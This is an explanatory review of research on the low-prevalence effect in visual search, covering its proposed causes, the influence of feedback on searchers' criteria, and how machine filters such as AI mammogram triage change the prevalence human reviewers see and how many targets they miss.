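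Habitual responses probably matter most when the target is obvious. According to the survey of earlier work in *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* (2025), the low-prevalence effect occurs even when people look for a horizontal line among vertical ones. Such a line stands out at a glance, so people seem unlikely to miss it because they quit searching early or doubt what it is.

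The pace of work also matters. Fleck and Mitroff's participants took less than three seconds per display on average. Airport screeners take about three to five seconds per bag, but radiologists typically spend 30 to 90 seconds on an X-ray and read fewer than 100 a day. Slips of the finger are therefore a plausible cause of some misses at a checkpoint, but less so in a reading room. They are also easy to prevent if the screener can run the belt back.

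### Attention drawn elsewhere

A searcher has to attend to an item before deciding whether it is the target. People looking for a red pen attend to red things and pass over the rest of the desk. Psychologists call this guidance. If a target is rare, its features may guide attention less strongly.

Eye-movement studies have often found that searchers take longer to first look at a rare target and longer to identify it once they have, according to *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (Dewis, Hout and colleagues, 2026). A stricter standard for judging items can't explain the delay before the first look, because the searcher has not judged the target yet. The delay fits weaker guidance, but a searcher who is working more slowly overall would show it too.

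Guidance could also help to explain why players of *Airport Scanner* missed rare kinds of item even though half of the bags contained something prohibited. Guidance can favour one kind of target over another, whereas stopping a search early affects all targets in the image. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* found that people can prioritise targets by degree. When they searched for several targets at once, detection improved step by step with how common each one was.

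Becker and colleagues tested the role of quitting more directly, with a task in which people could not end a search early. Letters drifted across a screen for 24 minutes, with 24 visible at any moment, and each took about six seconds to cross. People pressed a key when they saw a T (or, for some, an L), and had no key for reporting that there was no target. Others searched still displays that each stayed up for six seconds. For the analysis, the researchers divided the moving display into six-second periods. A target appeared in either 10% or 40% of these periods or of the still displays.

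Across the 193 people in the analysis, rarity lowered detection by about six percentage points in moving displays and about four in still ones, a difference that could easily be chance. If early quitting caused most of the extra misses, the drop should have been much smaller in the moving displays. Detection was poor throughout, and people found only 37% of rare targets in the moving displays.

In a second experiment, people looked for both Ts and Ls. One letter appeared in 40% of displays or periods and the other in 10%, so there was a target half of the time. People found the common letter 41% of the times it appeared and the rare one 37%, and the gap was again about the same in moving and still displays.

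Becker and colleagues suggest that rarity affects an earlier threshold, which determines which items the searcher examines. In a model that Marvin Chun and Jeremy Wolfe published in 1996, the visual system first gives every item in view a level of activation, which is higher if the item stands out or resembles the target. The searcher examines only the items whose activation is above the threshold. If rarity raises this threshold, the searcher examines fewer items. In a still picture, the searcher runs out of items to examine and stops, which looks like early quitting. In a moving one, the target drifts past unexamined.

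This neatly explains both tasks with one mechanism, but the experiments don't establish it. They didn't include eye tracking, so they can't show whether people examined fewer items. People said "no target" slightly faster when targets were rare (3.94 seconds compared with 4.20), but pressing a key did not bring up the next still picture any sooner. This removed the usual reason for quitting early and may have made the effect in still displays unusually small. The similar size of the two effects may therefore be weak evidence about ordinary searches, in which an answer ends the trial.

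The result from the moving display is still more relevant to people who monitor video, because rarity increased misses even when there was no image to dismiss. Hits in the moving display also clustered near the upper centre of the screen, which suggests that people may have kept their eyes there and waited for letters to come past. People monitoring real footage could have the same habit.

### Minds that wander

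Long runs of images without a target are boring, and a bored searcher's mind may wander. Dewis and colleagues tested whether this explains the low-prevalence effect. They recruited 60 people online to look for a T of a particular colour among Ls in 1,420 displays. A T appeared in 10% of displays for 27 of them and in half for the other 33. After a quarter of the displays, the researchers asked whether participants had just been thinking about the search or about something else. They gave no feedback on the searches, so that people who had just learned of a mistake would not blame it on a wandering mind.

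People missed more targets when they said their minds had wandered. In displays that contained a T, they also reported mind wandering more often if Ts were rare. Dewis and colleagues compared statistical models of the misses, and the best-fitting model included mind wandering but not prevalence. The evidence for it was eight to ten times stronger than for the models that included both.

Taken literally, this would mean that rarity has almost no direct effect. Dewis and colleagues concluded more cautiously that rarity causes many of the extra misses by making minds wander, but also has some direct effect. They pointed out that the best models were often only slightly better than the others, and that an explanation based on mind wandering alone would be hard to reconcile with the earlier research.

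Mind wandering may explain even less than that conclusion suggests. When people's minds wandered, they took longer to answer "no target" and raised more false alarms, whereas when targets were rare, they gave that answer faster and raised fewer false alarms. Mind wandering may well add to the misses, but it can't explain the whole pattern that rarity produces.

The statistical comparison also made an effect of prevalence harder to detect than one of mind wandering. Each person saw only one prevalence level, and the models included a separate baseline accuracy for each person, so those baselines could account for much of the difference between the two groups. They could not account for the effect of mind wandering in the same way, because it varied from one display to the next within each person. In the model that included both factors, low prevalence was still clearly associated with lower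 accuracy.

People reported clearly more mind wandering at low prevalence only after displays with a T, not after the far more numerous displays without one. This is odd, because a person's thoughts before a display appears can't depend on whether it will contain a T. The two estimates are imprecise enough that this could be chance, or what happened during the search may have influenced the answers. Withholding feedback would not fully prevent that influence, since Fleck and Mitroff's participants noticed many of their own misses.

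However, Dewis and colleagues suspect that they underestimated the role of mind wandering, because interrupting people every few displays to ask what they were thinking about kept bringing their attention back to the task. Baggage screeners don't get these interruptions at work. An experiment that changed how much people's minds wandered, instead of asking them about it, would give a clearer answer.

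### What the remedies reveal

People may miss some rare targets because they demand more evidence before reporting one, not only because they stop searching early. In 2007, Wolfe and colleagues gave people "speeding tickets" for answering too fast. People slowed down but still missed many rare targets. This fits the idea of a stricter standard, because a person who demands too much evidence will reject a gun even after looking for ten seconds. It is also possible, as Fleck and Mitroff suggested before the result was published, that people waited before starting to search or were distracted by having to watch their own speed.

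*Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven remedies that Wolfe and colleagues tried, including slowing people down, pairing two searchers, adding common targets alongside the rare ones and putting more than one target in an image. Only interrupting the search with short bursts of common targets, with feedback on each answer, raised detection of rare targets. It also increased false alarms. A looser criterion would produce both effects.

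*Errors in visual search* (2024) found that misses of clearly visible targets may be almost completely random, so a person who misses a target once may well find it on another look. If two searchers each miss 30% of targets independently, both will miss the same target only 9% of the time. But the paired searchers in the 2007 experiment worked together on the same task, so they may have failed because they relied on each other or copied each other's pace. The experiment is therefore a poor guide to double reading in breast screening, where two radiologists can judge the same mammogram separately.

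Even two independent readers would still miss a larger share of rare targets than common ones, though. If each reader misses 7% of common targets and 30% of rare ones, the pair would miss about 0.5% and 9%. The pair would find far more of the rare targets than one reader would, but the ratio between the miss rates would grow from about four to 18. The gain would also be smaller for targets that are hard to see, because *Errors in visual search* found that people miss more of those consistently.

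Another idea was to tell people where they had been looking, since many misses come from incomplete search. *Eye movement feedback fails to improve visual search performance* reports that this did not help. A 2025 study did find that intrinsic motivation, or interest in the task itself, reduced the effect. This is consistent with mind wandering playing a role, but motivated people may also search for longer, so the result does not identify a single cause.

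The most informative remedy is to ask people to pick the item most similar to the target in every display, whether or not the display contains a target. Taylor and colleagues (2022) tested this "similarity search", which requires no training, in *Eliminating the Low-Prevalence Effect in Visual Search With a Remarkably Simple Strategy*. In three experiments with about 40 adults each, people given the usual instructions showed a strong low-prevalence effect, but the researchers could not detect one in similarity search.

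The new instruction removes two suspected causes at once. Because people have to choose an item every time, they can't dismiss a display with a quick "no", and they don't have to decide whether the best candidate is good enough. The method's success therefore doesn't show which of these changes mattered.

*Reducing The Low Prevalence Effect* describes an attempt to separate them. People again clicked on the most T-like object, but some then had to say whether it was a true T. The effect came back in this decision, as people were less likely to accept a true T when true Ts were rare. In another experiment, people watched videos filmed on roads, clicked on the most hazardous place in each, then said whether a driver would need to respond to it. They located hazards equally well whether these were common or rare, but they more often decided that no response was needed when hazards were rare.

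In the road videos, rarity affected whether people judged something to be a hazard, but not whether they found it. This is strong evidence that a stricter standard can cause misses by itself, because people had just pointed at the hazards they dismissed. It also limits the practical use of similarity search, because a screener could point to the most gun-like object in every bag but would still have to decide which bags to open.

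### Does sensitivity fall as well?

Pooled experiments show a large shift in criterion and no clear change in d′. However, both Young's sonar observers and the radiologists in the clinic had a lower d′ when signals were rarer. A lower d′ does not necessarily mean that people see less well.

Suppose a searcher who inspects all 12 objects in the bag has a hit rate of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 4%, which gives a d′ of 3.03. If the searcher stops after nine objects but judges each one by the same standard, the hit rate falls by a quarter, to 67.5%. The false-alarm rate also falls by about a quarter, to 3%, because there are fewer harmless objects to mistake for a gun. The calculated d′ drops to 2.33, even though the searcher is just as good at recognising a gun after looking at it. Mind-wandering could lower d′ in the same way if the searcher answered "no target" without really looking.

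A stricter standard for each item can partly hide this loss. Every harmless object in a crowded bag can cause a false alarm, so a stricter standard can reduce false alarms more steeply than hits. That may be one reason d′ often stays level in experiments where people also quit early.

When hits fall but false alarms do not, the calculated d′ goes down, so a loss of sensitivity should be easier to see. *Target-rate effect in continuous visual search* (2022) found no effect of target frequency on false alarms when people watched a display without separate trials. The paper suggests that people who have to answer after every image sometimes guess that a target is present because most earlier images had one. People watching a continuous display never have to make such a guess. False alarms in Becker and colleagues' moving display did not clearly depend on prevalence either, though at under 2%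 they had little room to fall.

The false-alarm quota in Young's experiment would have had the same effect. Besides guessing to fill the quota, the observers may have stopped examining frames early or become worse at recognising a faint signal. Eye tracking could have helped to show which happened.

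## What happens when searchers never learn whether they were right?

In most laboratory studies of rare targets, people find out after every answer whether they were right. Screeners and analysts seldom do, particularly when they have missed something. Feedback changes how people respond to rarity. The pooled experiments showed a larger criterion shift when people got feedback after every trial, and in some tasks without feedback, rarity makes people *more* willing to report a target.

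### When the category grows

In *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment*, Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (2018) showed 21 Harvard students 1,000 coloured dots, one at a time, and asked whether each was blue. The dots ranged from very purple to very blue, and the students got no feedback. For some students, dots from the blue half of the range made up 50% of the first 200, and that share then gradually fell to 6%. By the end, these students called dots blue that they had rejected at the start. Students who saw a steady 50% did not change their judgments.

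Levari and colleagues call this prevalence-induced concept change. When examples of a category become rare, people widen the category to include borderline cases. As threatening faces became rare, people also judged more neutral faces to be threatening, and as unethical research proposals became rare, they rejected more of the ambiguous ones. Telling students that blue dots would become less common did not prevent the change. Neither did asking them to be consistent and offering $10 to the five most consistent.

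Concept change is the opposite of the low-prevalence effect. Instead of clearing a vague shape that might be a gun, the screener starts flagging hairdryers.

Levari and colleagues did not calculate d′ or c because nobody can say for certain whether a bluish-purple dot is blue. But a bag either contains a gun or does not, so a screener has less room to redefine the target, although an unclear image can still leave plenty of doubt.

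### The same task with and without feedback

In *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions* (2021), Lyu, Levari and colleagues had the same people judge whether dots were blue, 600 with feedback and 600 without. The researchers marked answers right or wrong by treating the middle of the colour range as the boundary of blue. In each set, the share of blue dots fell from 50% to 10% after the first 200. Across the 51 people analysed, this made them less likely to call a given shade blue with feedback and more likely to do so without it. Their sensitivity hardly changed.

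Lyu and colleagues suggest that people keep track of their errors when they get feedback, and of their answers when they don't. Take the earlier screener, who reports 90% of bags with a target and 10% of those without. If that screener's criterion stays the same, 1,000 bags produce these results:

| | 50% prevalence | 10% prevalence |
|---|---|---|
| "Target" answers | 500 | 180 |
| Misses | 50 | 10 |
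| False alarms | 50 | 90 |

Without feedback, the screener can count only their own "target" answers. A screener who doesn't know that targets have become rarer would naturally read the drop in those answers from 500 to 180 as a sign of being too strict, and start accepting weaker evidence. With feedback, the screener sees nine false alarms for every miss and tries to reduce the false alarms.

A screener who raised the criterion until misses and false alarms were equally common would end with a c of about 0.6 and miss about 25% of targets. If the two errors were equally bad, the ideal c would be about 0.9. Balancing the errors would therefore move the criterion in the right direction but not far enough, which may be one reason people adjust less than an ideal searcher would.

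### Blood cells, roads and faces

Searches with more realistic images have mostly produced a weaker result. Removing feedback shrinks or abolishes the conservative shift, but seldom reverses it.

Lyu, Trueblood and Wolfe (2025), in *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells*, tested 25 novices and 21 medical professionals, most of them laboratory technologists. A blast cell is an abnormal white blood cell that is often a sign of leukaemia. Each person judged 360 images with feedback and 360 without, and prevalence fell from 50% to 20% a third of the way through each set. With feedback, both groups became more conservative as blast cells became rarer, though the professionals shifted less. Without feedback, neither group changed significantly. The largest average change without feedback was a small liberal shift, from a c of 0.04 to −0.09, among novices who did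 that set first.

People without feedback seemed to keep the criterion they already had. Novices who had just finished the feedback set, where blast cells had become rare, began the no-feedback set with a criterion (c) of about 0.9. They did not relax it over the next 120 images, even though half of the cells were now blast cells. Professionals who started without feedback already had a c of 0.37, perhaps out of habit from work in which most cells are normal.

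Experience with feedback can affect later work without it. *How one block of trials influences the next* (2022), a large online study of skin lesions, found that low prevalence with feedback made people more conservative in the following block. According to Lyu and colleagues (2025), high prevalence with feedback made them more liberal. The skin-lesion study found no low-prevalence effect without feedback. There was a trend in the opposite direction, but it could have been chance.

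Kosovicheva, Wolfe and Wolfe (2022), in *Taking prevalence effects on the road*, tested drivers with video. They showed clips from dashboard cameras, each lasting a third of a second, and asked whether there was a hazard that required a response. Hazards appeared in half of the clips in one session and in 4% in the other. Separate groups of 16 people received different feedback:

| Feedback on individual answers | Missed at 50% | Missed at 4% | c at 50% | c at 4% |
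|---|---|---|---|---|
| After every answer | 18.2% | 39.7% | 0.24 | 0.99 |
| Only after a miss | 16.1% | 25.6% | 0.12 | 0.52 |
| None | 23.6% | 26.6% | 0.33 | 0.46 |

Without feedback, misses rose by only three percentage points, which could easily be chance. But 16 drivers are too few to rule out a real effect. The reported statistics imply a 95% confidence interval for the rise in c of roughly −0.15 to 0.4, whose upper end is more than half the rise with full feedback. These drivers also had some information about prevalence and their own performance, because the researchers told them before each session whether hazards would be rare or frequent, and a screen showed their overall accuracy every 60 trials.

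In *Highly dangerous road hazards are not immune from the low prevalence effect*, Song and Wolfe (2024) reanalysed the same answers. They used ratings from 48 other drivers, who had scored each clip from 0 (very safe) to 1 (very hazardous), to calculate how hazardous a clip had to look before people called it a hazard half of the time. When hazards were rare, this threshold rose by 0.30 with full feedback and by 0.13 with none, and even the smaller rise was statistically significant. The low-prevalence effect was thus weaker without feedback but still present, although Caruso and colleagues cite this work as showing the effect only with feedback.

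Responses to the road clips showed no sign of concept change. Song and Wolfe suggest that the scenes may have been too varied, since studies of concept change have used much more uniform images. They propose repeating the experiment with only moderately dangerous hazards, because people could more easily change their minds about whether those count as hazards.

In face matching, people decide whether two photographs show the same person, as an officer checking passports does. The target is a mismatch, which could mean someone is using another person's passport. *The persistent low-prevalence effect in unfamiliar face-matching* (Papesh, Heisick and Warner, 2018) found the low-prevalence effect only when people received feedback. Without feedback, people missed somewhat fewer mismatches when these were rare and raised more false alarms, according to the summary by Lyu and colleagues (2025).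 Lyu and colleagues also describe two other face-matching studies without feedback. One found that people who did not know how common mismatches were became more willing to report them. The other, *You shall not pass* (2020), found no significant change in people's willingness to report a mismatch.

In all of these tasks, people judged one image, clip or pair of faces at a time. *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change* (Cox, 2026) used a true visual search, for a T among Ls, with targets in 80% or 20% of displays. When targets were rare, the 106 people who received feedback missed a larger share of them and gave up sooner on displays without one. The 98 people without feedback showed no reliable change in misses or search times, but they made more false alarms when targets were rare.

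Cox interprets the extra false alarms as concept change. But a more liberal criterion alone should also have reduced misses. If misses did stay the same while false alarms rose, the calculated d′ must have fallen, so some people may have been guessing more. Targets also appeared in one of every five displays, which is much more often than in airport screening.

### Knowing that targets are rare

Rarity can also increase misses when searchers get no feedback, as it did in Fleck and Mitroff's search for tools. Caruso and colleagues describe two studies by Wolfe, Van Wert and others that used very similar methods, except that only one gave feedback. The prevalence effect was larger with feedback but still occurred without it.

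The most likely explanation is that feedback matters mainly because it shows people how common targets are, which they can sometimes learn in other ways. Someone who can confidently recognise a hammer can tell that hammers have become rare, but novices who are unsure which cells are blast cells cannot easily tell whether these cells have become rarer or their own standard has changed. Lyu and colleagues (2025) make a similar point about people who are sure of their judgements.

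People can also know the prevalence in advance. In earlier work with blood cells, Trueblood and colleagues told novices and experts how common blast cells would be in each block, and both groups showed the low-prevalence effect without feedback. The radiologists who missed more cancers in the clinic than in the laboratory got no immediate feedback in the clinic, but they knew from experience that cancer is rare.

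How common people expect targets to be can differ from how common they are. *Self-Generated Expectations of Hazard Prevalence Affect Virtual Search and Rescue* examined this with 48 students, who played firefighters in a smoke-filled virtual building. Each trial had 25 gas cylinders, and the students had to remove the explosive ones, which they could identify only by their width. During training, an average of either two or six cylinders per trial were explosive. The researchers then told the students, accurately, whether the number would rise, fall or stay about the same.

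Students who faced fewer hazards in the test than in training removed more harmless cylinders than students who faced about the same number. They also removed more of the hazards, although every group missed few. The pattern held both in quiet sessions and in stressful ones with an alarm and the threat of an explosion. The students seem to have kept looking for as many hazards as they were used to, even though they had just heard that there would be fewer. Each combination of training and test had only about 12 students, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

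Instructions do have some influence. The same paper cites earlier experiments in which people missed more targets and made fewer false alarms when told that targets were extremely rare. In another experiment, people who had started with rare targets searched for longer when told that targets would now be common, but they still missed many of them.

Explaining the low-prevalence effect to people may not protect them from it either. Kosovicheva and colleagues warned half of another group of 32 drivers about the effect and asked them to look out for rare hazards. Across the whole group, drivers missed 37% of hazards at 10% prevalence and 57% at 1%. The warning made no significant difference, but each driver was shown only five hazards at 1% prevalence, so the experiment could have failed to detect a modest benefit.

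### Telling people that they miss more than they do

If searchers become too conservative because they see mostly false alarms and correct rejections, false reports of misses might make them less conservative. Jeremy Schwark and colleagues tried this in a letter search in 2012. On 20% of the displays without a target, the researchers told participants they had missed one. Participants then missed fewer real targets but raised more false alarms. They also earned points for right answers and lost points for wrong ones, so the false feedback may not have been the only cause.

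Melina Kunar and colleagues removed the points in *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. Sixty people without medical training searched 500 mammograms, 20 of which had a cancer added. One group of 20 received no feedback. After each of four blocks, the other two groups saw a message saying that most people missed 20% of cancers, followed by an invented miss rate of their own, which averaged 40% in one group and 16.5% in the other.

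People who believed they were doing badly missed fewer cancers than the group without feedback, but had more false alarms. Their criterion had become more liberal, and their d′ was no better. Feedback that overstated people's performance made no detectable difference. In a second experiment, Kunar and colleagues tried to reduce both misses and false alarms by giving people false feedback about both, but misses did not fall and false alarms increased.

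False feedback therefore seems to reduce misses but increase false alarms, as an instruction to report anything suspicious might. It would also be hard to sustain at work, since Lyu and colleagues (2021) point out that information is unlikely to keep working once people know it is unreliable. Schwark's group acknowledged that deceiving searchers could be unethical. Inserted targets allow truthful feedback instead, because the system can detect when a searcher has missed one.

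Kunar and colleagues also tried to motivate people without deceiving them. Signing a pledge to do their best reduced the low-prevalence effect in a letter search but not in a mammogram search, perhaps because a pledge adds little when a task already seems important. Emphasising the medical importance of the mammogram search did lead people to miss fewer cancers, though professional readers presumably don't need that reminder.

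### What to expect from a reviewer without feedback

The road experiments can be used to estimate how much laboratory studies with feedback could overstate the extra misses that rarity causes when reviewers get no feedback. Rarity raised c by 0.75 with full feedback and by 0.13 without it. If the same shifts applied to a screener with a d′ of 2.56 who misses 10% of common targets, the miss rate would rise to about 30% with feedback but only to 12% or 13% without it. This estimate is rough because 4% of the clips contained a hazard, and real targets can be thousands of times rarer.

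The advantage may also disappear if the reviewer already knows that targets are rare. Airport screeners do know this. They also learn that nearly every bag they stop is harmless, but hear nothing about the guns they missed. None of these experiments gave people feedback only on their false alarms. Such feedback would probably make people less willing to report a target, and Kosovicheva and colleagues suspect that something similar happens to drivers who repeatedly find they did not need to brake.

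Drone analysts are more likely than baggage screeners to start seeing threats in harmless scenes. Their targets are often ambiguous. A man digging beside a road could be burying a bomb or repairing a drain, and the analysts may never learn which. This makes their task more like judging whether a face is threatening than like finding a gun in a bag. The evidence for concept change in realistic images is weak, so this is a risk rather than a firm prediction. But a false alarm in military surveillance could lead to an attack on innocent people.

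The risk is probably greatest when an analyst moves from a busy area to a quiet one and, like the students in the virtual building, keeps expecting as many threats as before. An analyst who moves in the other direction may keep dismissing borderline cases long after real targets have become common.

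## How does a machine filter change the prevalence reviewers see, and what they miss?

If a machine filter removes a larger share of the non-targets than of the targets, targets become more common in what is left, and reviewers should miss a smaller share of them. But reviewers can't find targets that the filter has removed. When reviewers could otherwise look at everything, a filter raises the number of targets found only if the extra targets they find because of the higher prevalence outnumber the removed targets they would have found.

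### Prevalence on each side of the filter

Suppose that a share p of incoming items contain a target, and that the filter passes a share s of the targets and a share f of the non-targets. Out of N items, it passes Nps targets and N(1 − p)f non-targets. It discards the other Np(1 − s) targets and N(1 − p)(1 − f) non-targets. Dividing the targets in each pile by everything in that pile gives:

prevalence in passed material = ps / [ps + (1 − p)f]

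prevalence in discarded material = p(1 − s) / [p(1 − s) + (1 − p)(1 − f)]

Take a million items with a prevalence of 0.1%, and a filter that passes 90% of targets and 1% of non-targets:

| | Targets | Non-targets | Prevalence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incoming | 1,000 | 999,000 | 0.1% |
| Passed | 900 | 9,990 | 8.3% |
| Discarded | 100 | 989,010 | 0.01% (1 in 9,900) |

Targets are about 83 times as common in the material the filter passes as in the incoming material, and about a tenth as common in the material it discards.

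The first formula is Bayes' rule again. The filter multiplies the odds of a target by s/f, which is 90 here. Since s can't exceed 100%, a filter can raise prevalence greatly only if it passes very few non-targets.

### What the reviewer gains

Young's sonar results give a rough idea of the benefit. The observers found 48% of signals at 0.1% prevalence, 67.5% at 5% and 82% at 10%. A straight line between the last two points puts detection at 8.3% prevalence at about 77%. With the filter in place, a target has to get past the machine and then the reviewer:

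share of all targets found = 90% × 77% ≈ 69%

That is 21 percentage points more than without the filter, even though the filter removes a tenth of the targets. False alarms would fall from roughly 10,000 to 100, because observers raised them on about 1% of frames without a signal and would now see far fewer of those frames.

If the hit rate stayed at 77%, the filter would break even by passing 63% of targets, since 63% × 77% is about 48%. But passing fewer targets also lowers the prevalence reviewers see, which reduces the hit rate, so the filter has to pass about 68% to break even.

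In general, a filter increases the number of targets found only if

s > (hit rate on incoming material) / (hit rate on passed material)

A filter has to pass a larger share of targets to avoid increasing misses when the low-prevalence effect is weaker. In the dashboard-camera experiment by Kosovicheva and colleagues, drivers with feedback after every answer found 60.3% of hazards at 4% prevalence and 81.8% at 50%. If a filter raised prevalence from 4% to 50%, it would have to pass 74% of hazards for these drivers to find as many as they would without it. Drivers without feedback found 73.4% at 4% prevalence and 76.4% at 50%, so the filter would have to pass 96%.

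This assumes that reviewers would otherwise look at every item. Suppose instead that they can look at only a tenth of the million items. Without a filter, they would find 48% of the targets in that tenth, or about 5% of all targets. With the filter, they could look at every item it passed and find 69% of all targets. Even if the filter discarded half of the targets, they would still find about a third. An organisation that collects far more footage than its analysts can watch therefore has a strong case for a filter, whether or not the low-prevalence effect is large.

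### How good the filter must be

The filter in the example is very good, with a d′ of 3.6, whereas the sonar observers had a d′ of 2.3 at 0.1% prevalence. Someone who reported every item this filter passed would find 90% of targets and raise 9,990 false alarms. The unaided observers would find only 48% of targets and raise about 9,000. A reviewer working after the filter mainly helps by removing nearly all of the false alarms, but also misses 207 of the 900 targets that got through.

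A filter no more sensitive than the observers would not help them find more targets. With a d′ of 2.3, a filter that passes 90% of targets also passes about 16% of non-targets. Prevalence in the passed material is then only 0.56%, and observers find about 51% of the targets that reach them. That is 46% of all targets, slightly lower than without a filter. Observers would still have about 84% fewer items to search.

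Designers can also make the same filter more or less cautious by changing the score at which it passes an item. These are three settings of a filter with a d′ of 3.6, again using the sonar hit rates:

| Targets passed | Non-targets passed | Items to review per million | Prevalence in passed items | Prevalence in discarded items | Reviewer's hit rate | All targets found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
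| No filter | No filter | 1,000,000 | 0.1% | – | 48% | 48% |
| 99% | 10% | 101,000 | 1.0% | 1 in 90,000 | 53% | 52% |
| 95% | 2.5% | 26,000 | 3.7% | 1 in 19,500 | 63% | 60% |
| 90% | 1% | 10,900 | 8.3% | 1 in 9,900 | 77% | 69% |

The most cautious setting loses only 1% of targets, but it hardly helps because the reviewer still faces a prevalence of 1%. A manager might still prefer it because a second reviewer can catch targets that the first one missed. If a second person independently checked every passed item, the share of targets found would rise to about 77% at the most cautious setting and 85% at the strictest, and the second check would take about nine times as much work at the cautious setting. Both totals are optimistic because reviewers tend to miss the same difficult targets.

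### Lookalikes and shared mistakes

These calculations assume that the items the filter passes to the reviewer are no harder to judge than incoming ones, which is unlikely. A filter for guns can easily rule out a bag of clothes, but it may pass a bag with a hairdryer or a power drill. The bags without guns that reach the reviewer would then look more like bags with guns than the average bag does, and the reviewer's d′ would fall.

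In the example, the reviewer's d′ at 8.3% prevalence is about 3.1. If lookalikes reduced it to 2.4 and the false-alarm rate stayed at 1%, the reviewer would find 54% of the targets the filter passed on, and the filter would produce no net gain or loss. This drop is large, but Young's observers had a d′ of only 2.3 for the weaker signals, even at 10% prevalence.

The reviewer could make up for this by reporting targets on weaker evidence. With a d′ of 2.4 and a false-alarm rate of 5%, the hit rate would return to about 78%, with only 500 false alarms in the whole pile. So a filter can help even when it leaves harder material, provided that reviewers respond to the smaller pile by being less strict. Higher prevalence should encourage them to do so.

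The example also assumes that the human and the machine miss targets independently. If the filter discarded no targets, a reviewer with a 77% hit rate would find 770 of the 1,000 and miss 230. If the 100 targets the filter discards were all among those 230, the overall hit rate would stay at 77%. If all 100 were among the 770, it would fall to 67%. Shared mistakes therefore make a filter less harmful. They are a disadvantage when the machine works as a second reader that checks everything, because it misses the same targets the person missed.

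Breast screening offers some evidence on whether people and machines miss the same targets. *Assessing artificial intelligence in breast screening* (2025) tested an AI system on 306,839 mammograms, including those of 379 women whose cancer was found between screenings. The system flagged the mammograms of 152 of these women (40%). It presumably flags a much larger share of the cancers that radiologists find, since a system that flagged only 40% of all cancers would be of little use. If so, people and machines tend to miss the same cancers, though far from always. Some of the 379 cancers may not have been visible when the women were screened.

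### Filters for mammograms

Developers have proposed AI that would rule out mammograms with low scores so that radiologists don't have to read them. Such filters have to be cautious, so they don't change prevalence much.

Diagnostic Imaging (2025) reports on software that rated 58% of ordinary digital mammograms and 68% of three-dimensional ones as low risk. If radiologists read only the other 42% of the ordinary mammograms, prevalence would rise at most 2.4-fold, and only if none of the discarded mammograms showed cancer. At the cancer detection rate in New South Wales, prevalence would rise from 0.6% to less than 1.5%. If the sonar figures applied to mammograms, that increase would raise the hit rate by about four percentage points.

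The software's negative predictive value was about 99.8–99.9%, meaning that this share of the mammograms it rated low risk had no cancer. If 0.6% of women have cancer, even a randomly chosen set of mammograms would score 99.4%. Among 1,000 women, six of them with cancer, the software would rate 582 as low risk. About one of those 582 would have cancer, so the filter would discard between a tenth and a fifth of the cancers. The small rise in the hit rate would make up for losing only about 7% of them. Radiologists had a similar negative predictive value, however, so they would have missed some of the discarded cancers anyway.

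Some studies estimate the effects of such a filter from radiologists' past readings. Lab Manager's *AI-Assisted Breast Cancer Screening May Reduce Unnecessary Testing* describes a simulation with 11,592 mammograms, of which the AI rated 35% as negative. Removing those would have reduced callbacks from 1,159 to 897 per 10,000 women. The simulation kept the radiologists' original decisions on the remaining mammograms, so it doesn't account for any change in how they would have read a set with a higher proportion of cancers.

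Bernstein, Chung and colleagues (2026), in *A novel statistical framework for quantifying risks and benefits of AI automation*, propose a way to choose the score below which a mammogram can go unread, and apply it to 114,229 past mammograms. Past readings can show which cancers a threshold would have discarded, but not whether radiologists would find more of the remaining cancers.

AI has also done well in routine use. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (2025) reports 6.7 cancers found per 1,000 women with AI and 5.7 without it. Radiologists recalled similar shares of women in the two groups (3.7% and 3.8%). The study wasn't randomised, but it adjusted for differences in who read the mammograms and in how suspicious the AI rated them. Finding more cancers without recalling more women suggests that sensitivity improved,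 and that radiologists didn't just loosen their criterion for recall. The result doesn't isolate the effect of prevalence, because AI can also point out cancers that radiologists would have overlooked.

### Checking the discarded material

A cautious organisation might ask staff to spot-check the items the filter discards, where targets are rarest. In the original example, someone who checked 1,000 discarded items a day would come across a target about once every ten working days, and might well miss it.

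Those misses would make the filter look better than it is. Suppose staff checked the entire discarded pile and found 48 of its 100 targets. That 48% rate is optimistic, because Young measured it at a prevalence ten times as high. Staff would then know of 741 targets, made up of those 48 and the 693 that reviewers found in the passed material. The filter would seem to have passed 693 of the 741, or 94%, when it actually passed 90%.

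The targets the checkers missed would probably also be the hardest to see. If the filter discards mostly faint or partly hidden targets, checkers would find fewer than 48% of them, and the estimate would be further off. Inserting known targets ahead of the filter would avoid the need to find the real ones, but only if the inserted targets were realistic enough.

### Why most alarms are false

If we count each item the machine passes to reviewers as an alarm, the prevalence among those items is also the share of alarms that are right. The filter that raised prevalence from 0.1% to 8.3% therefore gave a false alarm for about 11 of every 12 items it passed. That 8.3% can look like a great improvement compared with the incoming material, or a poor record compared with a machine that is always right.

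False alarms outnumber correct ones whenever

(1 − p)f > ps

When targets are very rare, it is almost impossible to keep false alarms from outnumbering correct ones. If one bag in a million contains explosives, a baggage scanner that alarms for 95% of those bags and 5% of harmless bags would give more than 50,000 false alarms for each correct one. To make half of its alarms correct, its engineers would have to reduce the false-alarm rate to about one in a million harmless bags.

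When AI checks emergency scans for bleeding in the brain, the share of its alerts that are false depends on who gets scanned. *Diagnostic performance and clinical applications of artificial intelligence for intracranial bleeding detection* (2025) estimates that 40–50% of alerts are false among unselected emergency patients. Even if the software works equally well in both groups, the share is lower among high-risk patients, such as those with head injuries, of whom 35–37% have a bleed.

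People looking for rare targets mostly raise false alarms too, so a machine whose alarms are mostly false can still be right more often than an expert. In the nationwide screening study, 85% of the women recalled without AI did not have cancer, compared with 82% of those recalled with AI. Diagnostic Imaging's *AI-Initiated Recalls After Screening Mammography Demonstrate Higher PPV for Breast Cancer* describes a study of nearly 55,000 women in which recalls that AI initiated were 85% more likely to be right than those that one of two radiologists initiated.

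Warden, Wickens and colleagues (2023), in *Fast, Accurate, but Sometimes Too-Compelling Support*, note that people's trust in automation falls more after false alarms than after misses. This makes sense, because every false alarm takes the reviewer some effort to check, but a reviewer who relies on the machine may never learn of its misses. A reviewer who has dismissed 11 alarms in a row may dismiss the twelfth without looking properly.

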